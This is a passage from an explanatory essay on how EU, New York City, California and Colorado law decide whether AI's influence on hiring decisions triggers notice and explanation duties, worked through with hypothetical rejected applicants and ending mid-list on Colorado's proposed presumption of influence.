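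But B has a different right under the GDPR, to ask for the personal data the employer holds. That would probably include the interview notes and the summary, so B could check whether the best answer was missing. This right has no threshold for AI influence, because it covers personal data whether or not anybody used AI. However, B has to think of asking, and the documents won't show how the recruiter used them.

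### What the explanation must contain

The Court of Justice considered what the explanation must contain in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit assessor. According to the press release on the judgment, the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her credit standing insufficient. Yet the information that Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

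An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores from the months before and after hers. The Court of Justice instead held that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Sending them an algorithm or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise or easy to understand.

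The judges suggested that a company might tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. A's employer could say, for example, that two more years of relevant experience would have moved A from 640th to 90th, which would be much more useful to A than a formula.

The comparison still wouldn't show A how much the tool influenced the decision, because it changes A's data rather than removing the tool. To understand what happened, A would also need to know that the recruiter opened no files ranked below 100th. The GDPR's separate duty to explain the consequences of the processing should cover this, at least if the employer already knew where the recruiter would stop.

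A company can't refuse to explain just by calling its method a trade secret. It must show the information it claims is secret to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to release. The CJEU found that an Austrian law that normally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR. An employer therefore can't refuse to explain just because its software supplier keeps the scoring method confidential.

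### Article 22 has not changed yet

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would have listed the cases in which organisations may make solely automated decisions, instead of stating a general right not to be subject to them. It would also have specified that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. A's employer could then have relied on the contract exception without showing that reading 1,000 files was impractical. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to make automated decisions easier.

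The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, seem to have dropped the idea early. A Council draft no longer contained it, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The list of remaining GDPR changes in the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), dated June, doesn't mention automated decisions either. In the European Parliament, a draft report from the same month largely kept the existing safeguards, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

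The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026. Parliament is expected to settle its own in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and the two sides can negotiate a final law only after that. Until they finish, Article 22 remains as it was when the Court of Justice decided SCHUFA.

### The AI Act's four conditions

The AI Act starts from a list of uses that legislators consider high-risk, including filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Developers of high-risk systems must meet requirements that include data quality, documentation and human oversight. The organisations that use these systems, which the Act calls *deployers*, have their own duties.

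A list like this can easily include harmless systems. A program that only deletes duplicate applications is arguably recruitment software, but few people would think it dangerous. Article 6(3) therefore exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". According to the Act's preamble, such a system has no impact on the substance of a decision, and thereby on its outcome. To qualify, the system must be intended for at least one of four kinds of task.

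| The system is meant to... | Example from the Act's preamble | A similar use in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| perform a narrow procedural task | Finding duplicates among applications | Deleting the second copy of an application |
| improve the result of finished human work | Making a drafted document sound more professional | Polishing a rejection letter the recruiter wrote |
| detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a human properly reviews the matter | Checking whether a teacher departed from their usual grading | Noticing that a recruiter marked Friday's candidates lower |
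| prepare for an assessment | Indexing, searching or translating files | Translating a foreign certificate |

The last condition is the most doubtful, because plenty of preparatory work affects the outcome. If the software mistranslates a certificate, the recruiter may reject someone for lacking a qualification they have. A ranking is also preparation, in the sense that a recruiter uses it before assessing anyone. SCHUFA had tried much the same argument about its scores.

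Legislators dealt with the ranking problem by excluding *profiling* from the exemption, so a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their performance at work or their reliability. A tool that scores job applicants does this, so it can't be exempt, even if the recruiter never looks at the scores.

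In hiring, the phrase "materially influencing" therefore matters less than its prominence suggests, because the profiling exception already covers most of the tools likely to influence a recruiter. Colorado's legislators chose almost the same phrase, but much more depends on it in their law.

The AI Act also applies its test earlier than Article 22 does. Before selling the system, the developer decides whether its intended purpose fits one of the conditions, and must document the assessment. This is practical because nobody has to reconstruct how much a particular recruiter relied on a particular score. But a company with a commercial interest in the answer is judging its own product, much as managers judge whether their own accounting errors are material. The system's actual use may also differ from its intended purpose. A recruiter who opens only the files that a search tool returns is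 using the tool to reject people, whatever the developer intended. If an employer changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, the Act gives the employer the developer's duties.

The summary of B's interview shows how hard this can be to judge. The employer used a general-purpose language model, which its developer probably didn't design for recruitment. If the model only condensed the notes, the employer could argue that it performed a preparatory task. If it added that B was "weak on leadership", it evaluated B, and the employer would struggle to deny that this was profiling. Yet a neutral summary that left out B's best answer might have harmed B more than a critical one that the recruiter disagreed with.

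### Notice for both applicants

Article 26(11) requires a deployer to inform people if it uses a listed high-risk system to make, or "assist in making", decisions about them. This applies even if the deployer didn't rely heavily on the system. All 1,000 applicants would therefore receive the notice about the ranking tool, including A, B and the ten who got jobs. According to the preamble, the notice should describe the system's purpose and the type of decisions involved, and mention the right to an explanation.

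That right is in Article 86. It applies when a deployer makes a decision "on the basis of" a listed high-risk system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. "On the basis of" is easier to satisfy than "solely", since a recruiter can base a decision on both a score and other things. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already gives the person the same right.

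A would clearly qualify for an explanation under one law or the other, because the rank was the employer's only basis for the rejection. B's employer would say that it based the rejection on the interview and that the ranking only helped B. B would have a better argument about the summary, if the system that produced it was high-risk and the recruiter relied on it. But B might never find out about the summary, because the notice will mention only the ranking tool if the employer treats the summariser as exempt.

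Together, the two articles form a reasonable design. A deployer can easily send everyone a short standard notice, while an individual explanation takes work and is worth much more to someone who has lost something. The drawback, as with any broad notice, is that A and B receive identical messages.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but EU negotiators provisionally agreed on 7 May to amend the AI Act, separately from the GDPR changes (Truth on the Market, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026). The deal set fixed dates for the rights under Article 26(11) (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*). The amendment took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for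 listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products already covered by EU safety laws, such as toys and lifts.

Article 86 is in a different chapter from the duties that legislators postponed, so lawyers may argue about when it starts to apply. But it covers only high-risk systems and can do little until the rules that classify those systems are in force. For now, A has to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, and B on the right to request personal data.

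### Labels for content

Article 50 of the AI Act has a different kind of disclosure rule, for content that people might mistake for something else. A deployer must disclose that it has used AI to make or alter a *deepfake*, meaning an image, recording or video that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. It must also disclose when AI has made or altered text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. These duties are due to start on 2 August 2026, and the postponement for high-risk systems doesn't cover them.

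Publishers need not label AI-generated text if a human has reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. This exemption applies even when AI influence is close to total. A newspaper could have a model write a whole article, have an editor check it, and print it without telling readers that AI was used.

The exemption makes sense if readers mainly want to know that somebody has checked the facts and will answer for mistakes, but less sense if they care who wrote the article. It also raises the problem of the token reviewer again, because Article 50 doesn't specify how carefully the editor must read. And it would be a bad model for hiring. Employers are always legally responsible for whom they reject, so if responsibility and a quick review removed the duty to disclose, employers would hardly ever have to tell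 applicants that they used AI.

The employer wouldn't have to label the rejection letters to A and B, because they aren't deepfakes and nobody publishes them to inform the public. The language model's developer has a separate duty to mark AI-generated text in a way that machines can detect, though A and B wouldn't see the mark. The duty doesn't apply if the model only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user gave it. This exception is another materiality test, which compares the output with the input. It would probably cover polishing a letter the recruiter had written, but not writing one from a one-line instruction.

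### When content is "AI-generated enough"

Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, examined how these duties would work in practice, using the March 2026 second draft of an EU code of practice on labelling. The draft had an "AI GENERATED" icon for content that AI had produced with no human contribution except the prompt, and an "AI MODIFIED" icon for existing human work that someone had partly altered with AI. A publisher could also use a plain AI icon with its own explanation, or let people click to see which parts AI had changed.

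The icons describe how much of the content AI made, but that doesn't determine whether the content needs a label. A cartoon dragon can be entirely AI-generated without deceiving anyone. A genuine photograph may need a label if someone has used AI to add a politician, even though most of the picture is untouched. The draft left the scope of the main definitions and exceptions to guidelines the Commission was writing at the same time.

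The draft had no separate icon for small improvements such as noise reduction or automatic subtitles. Sekwenz argues that disclosure should depend on whether AI materially changes the person, event, statement or evidence that the content represents. This is a better test than a list of harmless tools. Automatic subtitles are usually trivial, but if they drop the word "not" from a minister's answer, they change the statement. Extending the background of a photo to add sky is harmless, but using the same tool to double the crowd at a rally is misleading. The test is hard to apply, though, because a platform handling millions of uploads can detect the use of a tool much more easily than it can judge what the change means.

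Labels are also sometimes applied wrongly and sometimes missing. Sekwenz cites a study of TikTok's COVID-19 warnings in which researchers examined videos by hand and found that 37.3% were benign but had a warning, while 7.7% were harmful or misleading and had none. Those warnings were about a topic rather than AI, so the rates may not apply to AI labels, but AI labels that depend on automatic detection could fail in similar ways. A false AI label could make people doubt a genuine recording.

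The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires them to report to a public database their reasons for restricting content. Sekwenz counted 153 million reports filed under the heading "Synthetic Media" between September 2023 and April 2026.

| Measure | Reports | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the content | 129.79 million | 84.8% |
| Making it less visible | 19.08 million | 12.5% |
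| Labelling it | 1.42 million | 0.9% |
| Other limits on visibility | 1.16 million | 0.8% |

Facebook filed 77% of the reports, so these figures largely describe one company's practice. Sekwenz also warns that the figures count reports rather than pieces of content, and don't establish that a platform acted because the content was synthetic. They also don't show how often platforms label content without reporting it. A database of restrictions will contain more removals than labels, since a platform that labels a video and leaves it up may not think it has restricted anything. The reports also end three months before the labelling duties in Article 50 were due to begin.

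## New York City and California, where the test is whether AI replaces human judgment

Some New York City employers have had to notify job applicants about AI since 2023, and California will add a similar duty on 1 January 2027. European employers won't have to notify applicants about high-risk AI until December 2027. In New York City and California, the duty depends on how far software replaces the judgment of the person who would otherwise decide, and employers make the first assessment. Very few New York City employers seem to have disclosed anything, and nobody knows how many of the others should have.

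### What New York City requires

New York's City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and it took effect in 2023, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates must have the tool independently audited for bias. It must also post a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates ten business days in advance (Thrift, *The NYC Local Law 144 Bias Audit Just Got Real*, 2026). The notice must list the qualifications and characteristics that the tool will assess.

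The main figure in an audit summary is the impact ratio. For a tool that picks which candidates advance, the auditor divides the share of a group that the tool selected by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply in the hiring example, and the tool puts 60 men and 40 women in the top 100. The selection rates are 12% and 8%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.67. By another rule of thumb, US employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination.

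Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a tool's ratios but doesn't forbid them to use a tool with a low ratio. The required ratios cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age, so a tool that moves older applicants down the list could still have perfect ratios. The city's rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

None of this tells candidates how much the tool influenced the decision about them. A candidate would learn in advance that the employer would use a tool, but wouldn't learn afterwards whether anyone had opened their file.

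### Three ways to "substantially assist"

The law covers software that issues a "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation, if the employer uses it "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Gibson Dunn's *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* quotes the full definition. In ordinary English, "substantially assist" would cover most software that a recruiter finds useful. But the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined the phrase more tightly. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, an employer meets the definition if it does any of the following:

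- relies solely on the output and considers no other factors
- uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a human's decision

The law firm Proskauer noted in *New Proposed Rules on New York City Law* (2022) that DCWP's proposed definitions narrowed some of the statute's broader wording.

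Sole reliance resembles the European Union's "solely" and raises the same doubts about token reviewers. Overruling would cover software that stops a recruiter from inviting anyone who scores below 60. It probably wouldn't cover a recruiter who likes an application but has second thoughts after noticing the low score, because the recruiter has changed their own mind.

The weight test is more unusual because it is quantitative. An employer that adds up scores can apply it by checking the percentages, but the results are odd.

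| How the employer marks candidates | AI's share of the total | Heaviest criterion | Does the weight test apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI score 34%, interview 33%, written test 33% | 34% | AI score | Yes |
| AI score 45%, recruiter's overall assessment 55% | 45% | Recruiter's assessment | No |
| AI skills score 25%, AI experience score 25%, interview 30%, written test 20% | 50% | Interview | Arguably not |

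The test clearly covers only the employer that gives AI the smallest share. DCWP could also cover the last employer by treating two scores from one tool as a single output. It would have more trouble covering the employer in the middle row, which might have had good reasons to combine its interview and written test into one "assessment."

The percentages can also be misleading, because a criterion affects the ranking only to the extent that candidates differ on it. Suppose the AI score and the interview score are each out of 100, and the AI counts for 30% of the total and the interview for 70%. The AI scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, while interviewers give nearly everyone a similar mark, with a standard deviation of 5. The AI score contributes a spread of 0.3 × 20 = 6 points to the total, and the interview only 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. If the two scores are uncorrelated, the AI score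 accounts for 6² / (6² + 3.5²), or about 75%, of the variance in the totals. An employer could accurately report that the interview counted for more than twice as much as the AI, even though the AI mostly determined the ranking.

Many recruiters don't assign percentage weights to criteria. They read the file, look at the score and form an impression, and if asked afterwards which criterion weighed most, they would probably be guessing. The employer in the running example uses the rank to decide who gets an interview, and then perhaps doesn't use it again. The rank has no percentage weight, but it is the only factor in the decision for anyone below 100th place.

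### 391 employers, 18 audits

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for a posted audit report and a notice, searching as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

More than nine in ten employers had no audit on their websites, but the study can't establish that they were breaking the law. An employer with no posted audit might not use any such software. It might use a tool but have decided that some other criterion carries more weight, in which case the law requires no audit or notice. Or it might be ignoring the law. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell these cases apart.

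Nobody outside the companies knows how many employers had tools above the threshold and so had to post an audit. If it was 20, the 18 audits represent 90% compliance, but if it was 200, they represent 9%. Some companies may never have worked out whether their own tools were above the threshold.

Nearly all the ratios in the posted audits were above 0.8, perhaps because the tools were mostly fair. But an employer whose audit showed a ratio of 0.67 would have had a strong reason to stop using the tool, or to reconsider whether its recruiters gave the score enough weight to require an audit. The good results are weak evidence about hiring tools in general, because only 18 audits were posted and we can't see the ones that employers kept private.

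### What the state's auditors found

New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of DCWP's enforcement in December 2025. It covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCWP had found one violation among 32 companies. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that DiNapoli's team reviewed the same companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance.

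The gap could mean that DCWP didn't look hard enough, or that outsiders can't easily tell whether a tool meets the definition. The audit supports the first explanation. It called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews and poor complaint handling, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The second probably contributed too. The 17 are only potential violations, and DiNapoli's announcement (reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025) said DCWP had particular trouble identifying non-compliance when employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit.

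Complaints can't make up for this, because a regulator that waits for them will hear least about the employers that disclose least.

DCWP agreed to adopt most of the audit's 13 recommendations, which push it to look for violations itself. The City Council has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, in *Local Law No. 25* (2026). Better enforcement should catch employers that plainly rely on a ranking and post nothing, but it will do less about those that can plausibly argue they gave another factor more weight than the ranking.

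### When only the employer can see the threshold

Employers decide for themselves whether Local Law 144 applies to them, much as company managers decide whether a fact is material to investors. But an outside auditor reviews the company's accounts every year, and bad news that managers leave out often reaches the share price eventually. Under Local Law 144, an outside auditor gets involved only after the employer has accepted that the law applies. Nobody checks an employer's decision that it doesn't apply, and there may be no record of it.

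Employers also have an incentive not to disclose. An employer that posts an audit admits that its software heavily influences its decisions, and gives potential plaintiffs ratios to work with. If it posts nothing, it looks the same as an employer that reads every application by hand. Until enforcement improves, the law mainly burdens employers that try to comply.

One remedy would be to make employers record their reasons whenever they decide that a hiring tool falls below the threshold. US federal agencies already have to publish a summary of their reasons when they decide that an AI use presumed to be high-impact is not, and the EU's AI Act requires developers to document a similar judgment. A New York employer might have to file a statement such as "we rank applications with software, but give the interview more weight". If that statement is false, a regulator can prove it more easily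 than it can work out why an employer disclosed nothing.

Requiring every employer to send that sentence to every applicant would be close to an any-use rule and would produce the same unnecessary notices. Having employers file it with DCWP instead would avoid those notices. An employer that uses a ranking tool could still deny having one, but it would have to make a false statement to DCWP to do so.

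### How California narrowed its definition

The California Privacy Protection Agency started with a threshold close to New York's. Its *Draft Text of Regulations* (October 2024) covered any technology that processes personal information to "execute a decision, replace human decisionmaking, or substantially facilitate human decisionmaking". Software substantially facilitated a decision if a person used its output as "a key factor", for instance by treating a score as a primary factor. This was somewhat looser than New York's weight test, since a decision can have several key factors but usually only one heaviest criterion.

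Businesses objected that this wasn't automated decision-making. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, accused the California Privacy Protection Agency of turning a privacy statute into "broad AI regulation" and wanted the right to opt out limited to significant decisions made without human involvement. Another objector, in a letter the agency published, gave the example of a person who consults a medical diagnostic but still makes the decision.

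The example is a good argument against a rule that covers every useful tool. It is less persuasive for hiring, where an employer can use a score to avoid evaluating the applicant.

In May 2025 the agency replaced "substantially facilitate" with "substantially replace", which it defined as using the output to make a decision without human involvement. In its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the agency said it wanted to concentrate on "a higher-risk use", simplify matters for businesses and bring its rules closer to the law elsewhere. It also removed insurance and criminal justice from the list of significant decisions, and deleted a duty to notify people after an adverse decision. It left open the possibility of revisiting the definition.

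Technology companies, civil society groups and Governor Gavin Newsom had lobbied over the rules, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The agency's board voted 5–0 to adopt them in July 2025.

The table shows how much the change matters if the employer uses the ranking tool's score in different ways.

| How the employer uses the score | New York City | California's 2024 draft | California's final rules |
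|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter opens only the top 100 files | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Recruiter approves each rejection without opening the file | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Recruiter analyses every file but gives the score the most weight | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Recruiter analyses every file and treats the score as important, but not the most important factor | Not covered | Probably covered | Not covered |
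| Recruiter analyses every file and gives the score little weight | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The two laws now differ in the third row. New York's definition depends on the weight given to the score, so it can apply however careful the human is. California's final definition depends on what the human does, so it may not apply even when a score dominates the decision, as with Article 22 of the GDPR.

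### What counts as human involvement

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) set three conditions for human involvement: the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

In comments summarised in the agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, critics argued that this would let companies escape the rules by adding a nominal reviewer. They said a human with "even glancing involvement" would be enough to exempt a system, and that companies could in effect certify themselves exempt. Some believed businesses in New York had already used this strategy to avoid Local Law 144. Others warned of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily, and asked the agency to require that reviewers have enough time and resources as well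 as authority.

The agency replied that a company can't certify itself exempt, because using covered technology without following the rules would violate the law. It added that analysing an output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources to it.

On paper, the agency is right about the simplest way to try to avoid the rules, which is to add a human reviewer in name only. A recruiter who clicks "approve" 900 times hasn't analysed anything, and one who isn't allowed to depart from the ranking has no authority. Under the regulations, a company is still covered if its human reviewer doesn't meet all three conditions, and its explanation to applicants may need to describe what that person does.

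Less crude versions are harder to rule out. Suppose the employer has a trained recruiter with full authority spend 20 seconds on each of the 900 files below the cut-off. This would take five hours and might well change none of the results. It is unclear whether it counts as analysis, because the agency told critics that reviewers must devote the time the task needs, but told businesses that reviewers needn't look at "all" the information. The regulations don't set a minimum time or require a record of what the reviewer considered.

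The conditions also cover only the review procedure, not its effect on decisions. A conscientious reviewer could satisfy all three and still agree with the software every time, either because the software is good or because the score has influenced how the reviewer reads everything else. The agency treats decisions without human involvement as riskier, which is reasonable only if reviewers correct mistakes. Researchers have run experiments to test whether they do.

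The reply that a company can't certify itself exempt is also weaker than it sounds, because evasion could be illegal and still go unnoticed, which was the critics' worry. A company that believes its reviewer meets the three conditions sends no notice. It also doesn't have to do the risk assessment that the regulations require for automated decisions, unless something else it does requires one, such as handling sensitive personal data. The agency can conduct audits and investigate complaints, so it could ask an employer when a recruiter opened each file and how often they departed from the ranking, but it would first need a reason to suspect that employer.

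### What a Californian applicant would learn

The notice must reach people before or when the company collects the personal information that it plans to process. It must cover:

- the specific purpose of the technology, in plain language and not in generic terms such as "to make a significant decision"
- the right to opt out, or the exception that removes it
- the right to ask how the company used the technology in the person's own case
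- a statement that the company may not retaliate against anyone who uses their rights
- how the technology processes personal information, and which categories of information affect the output
- what type of output it produces and how the company uses that output to decide
- how the company will decide about someone who opts out, if opting out is possible

The explanation of how the company uses the output comes closest to disclosing AI influence. Under the regulations, it may include whether the output is the sole factor in the decision or what the other factors are. This is only an example of what a company might write, but a company would find it hard to explain its use of the output honestly without it. If a notice read "we open only the files that our software ranks in the top 100", A would know almost everything worth knowing before spending an evening on the application.

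Job applicants often won't be able to opt out. An employer can refuse an opt-out request if it uses the technology only to assess how well candidates would do the job, and the technology works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The employer also decides whether it meets these conditions, though it must name the exception in its notice.

After the rejection, A has to ask how the decision was made. The employer must then explain the logic of the technology and how it used the output to decide about A, which may include A's own score and whether the score was the sole factor. It can leave out trade secrets. The agency deleted the requirement to send a notice after adverse decisions, which Colorado's legislators kept in their law. Someone who ignored the first notice among fifty others therefore gets no reminder when the information would be most useful.

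According to the law firm Littler, the rules apply to businesses that have revenue above $26.6 million or process large volumes of personal data, and exclude small employers and non-profits.

### A and B under the two laws

A has a good case in both places. In New York, the employer relied solely on the rank when it chose whom to consider. Local Law 144 defines an employment decision as screening candidates, so that choice counts in itself, even if the employer objects that the hiring process as a whole also included files and interviews.

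In California, the employer's best argument is that a trained recruiter saw the whole ranked list and could open any file. That probably meets the conditions on knowledge and authority, but not the one on analysis, since the recruiter looked at no other information about A. The agency supported this reading when it refused businesses' request to exempt search software that recruiters use to narrow a pool of candidates. It reasoned that the rules should apply if such software makes a significant decision without human involvement. By that logic, a recruiter who searches applications for one keyword and never opens those without it might owe those applicants a notice too.

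B would receive the same notice as A in either place, because the employer has to send it before it knows how the candidates will rank. Neither law gives B much beyond that notice. The recruiter interviewed B, so the rejection would count as having human involvement in California unless the recruiter ignored the interview and adopted the model's summary. In New York, the summary might not count even if it outweighed everything else, because a few paragraphs of prose are hard to describe as a "simplified output" like a score or a ranking. If the model had added a rating of "3 out of 5", the employer would have had to consider how much weight that rating carried in the decision.

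The rejection letters trigger neither law, since the recruiter had already decided.

As in Europe, B's best option in California is to ask for the personal information the employer has collected, which arguably includes the interview notes and the summary.

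## Colorado's attempt to define material influence

Whether Colorado's rules on automated decisions apply depends on how much the software affected the decision. In California, an employer is exempt from such rules if a competent person with authority analyses each case, but in Colorado that isn't automatically enough. Colorado's legislators left much of the detail to the Attorney General, Phil Weiser, whose staff have spent the second half of 2026 trying to specify how much influence is material.

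### From "substantial factor" to "materially influence"

Colorado passed its first AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, in 2024. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) calls it the first comprehensive state AI law in the US. The law required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care, mainly to protect people from discrimination. It covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, such as whether someone gets a job, a home or a loan.

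According to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, Colorado's law only required that the AI assist the decision and be capable of altering it. A score that a recruiter saw and ignored might have met this test, because it could have changed the recruiter's mind.

The 2024 law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis convened a working group to address objections to it, and the replacement act, SB 26-189, contains several of the group's recommendations, according to FPF, a privacy think tank. Polis signed the new act on 14 May 2026. It drops the duty of reasonable care and the mandatory risk-management programmes and impact assessments, as Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules* (2026) explains. Most of what remains concerns disclosure, so the threshold for disclosure matters more than it did in the old law. The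 new act also has no exemption for small organisations or non-profits, according to Zweifel-Keegan, so an employer too small for California's rules could still owe notices in Colorado.

Under the new act, software "materially influences" a decision if its output is a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision and affects the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying, or otherwise meaningfully altering how" someone makes the decision.

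The wording of the second condition helps applicants like A. With so few posts, A could rarely prove that they would have got a job without the ranking. But the act lists ranking as a way of affecting the outcome, and also mentions altering how someone makes the decision. A ranking that determined which files the recruiter opened clearly altered how the recruiter decided. The employer could reply that "including" still requires some effect on the result, but under that reading the law would rarely apply where most applicants fail.

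The law firm Goodwin says the new act may have lowered the threshold, which fits the ordinary meaning of the words. Mondaq's article called "materially influence" a higher bar when the working group proposed it, and that reading fits the legal definitions. The 2024 law only required that the AI could have altered the decision, whereas the new act requires that it actually affected the outcome.

A lawsuit by xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, adds some uncertainty. xAI sued in April 2026 to challenge the 2024 law, a month before Polis signed its replacement. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on 8 October that the case was continuing and enforcement was suspended. It isn't clear how a challenge to repealed provisions would delay the new ones. Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January 2027 as the start date in a 20 November article.

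### What the two notices contain

The general notice before the decision, which an employer could post on its careers page, must also explain how to get more information.

The notice after an adverse outcome is much more demanding, at least in the August version of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*. It would have to describe the software's role in the decision and the role of any human reviewer. In one of the department's examples, an employer tells an unsuccessful candidate that an automated score counted equally with the interviewers' scores. The deployer would also have to give the principal reasons for the outcome, and couldn't just cite its "internal standards or policies". If a score was one of those reasons, the notice would have to include the score and identify the personal data behind it.

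An accurate notice to A might read: "Our software ranked you 640th out of 1,000 applicants, mainly because you have less than two years' experience in sales. Our recruiter opened only the top 100 applications and did not read yours." In Colorado the employer would have to send this notice, while California's rules would let A find out something similar only by asking.

A could then ask to correct factual errors in the data, such as a wrong employment date, but not the rank itself. A could also ask a human to reconsider the decision, to the extent commercially reasonable. This would be the first time anybody read A's application. If all 900 people whose files nobody opened asked for this, the employer might fill all ten posts before finishing the reviews.

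The draft also says a deployer breaks the law if it can't explain how its software materially influenced a decision. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, that this would in practice prohibit software whose individual results nobody can explain. It probably would, but a notice from an employer that doesn't know why its software ranked A 640th would be of little use to A. The more serious problem is a milder form of the one the European Union has with "solely". An employer whose software crosses the threshold has to do more than send a message, so it has more reason to argue that its software doesn't cross it.

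### Two definitions of "de minimis"

On 11 August 2026, in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law asked the public to choose between two definitions of a de minimis factor. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the choice will determine whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting tools.

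| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI output is de minimis if... | it had only a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" impact on the outcome | it was not a "substantial factor" in the decision |
| If other factors mattered more | This alone doesn't make the output de minimis | The output may be de minimis if independent factors mattered significantly more |
| Questions about the output | Did the decision-maker review it before deciding? Did the decision agree with it? | Did it play a significantly smaller role than other information? |
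| Questions about the human | Did they see the primary evidence or only the output? Was their judgment independent of the output? | Did they analyse other information, and did it support the outcome? Did they understand the subject? Did they have authority to decide otherwise? |

The questions under Standard 1 are mostly about whether the output could have swayed the decision-maker, while those under Standard 2 are mostly about whether the decision-maker did a proper job. Decision-makers who do a proper job are often swayed less, but a low score can still affect how a careful recruiter reads a file. Standard 2 is close to California's test for human involvement, although it also depends on how large a role the software played relative to the other evidence.

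The difference is clearest in a close case. Suppose two candidates are competing for the last job, and the employer bases 85% of each candidate's marks on an interview and 15% on an AI score.

| Candidate | Interview (85%) | AI score (15%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 82 | 60 | 78.7 |
| Second | 80 | 80 | 80.0 |

The second candidate gets the job because of the AI score, although the first did better in the interview. Standard 1 would easily cover this, because a factor that changed who got the job wasn't trifling. Under Standard 2, the employer could argue that the interview had more than five times the score's weight and therefore played a significantly larger role. If that argument succeeded, the score would be de minimis even though it decided who got the job, which would be a strange result.

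Standard 2 partly addresses this problem because it includes whether the other information supported the outcome, and here the interview marks favoured the rejected candidate. But this is only one of five factors to consider, and the employer would have to compare the two candidates to notice the problem. An interview mark of 82, viewed alone, may seem consistent with rejection in a round where most people fail.

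Business groups mostly wanted the higher threshold or one higher still. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, had complained in July that "non-de minimis" was a much lower bar than California's. NetChoice, another trade association, argued that material influence should require "substantial, actual reliance" on the output. The Chamber supported Standard 2 because it thought Standard 1 would cover nearly any output a decision-maker looked at and happened to agree with.

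### When the law would presume influence

Both standards contain the same rebuttable presumption, a conclusion the law draws unless the deployer shows otherwise. It applies when an AI output narrows the options, sets a threshold, or produces something like a rank, score or recommendation, and meets three conditions:

- it is about the person whom the decision concerns
- the decision-maker reviewed it before or while deciding, or somebody used it to screen the data the decision-maker saw
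- it is consistent with the outcome

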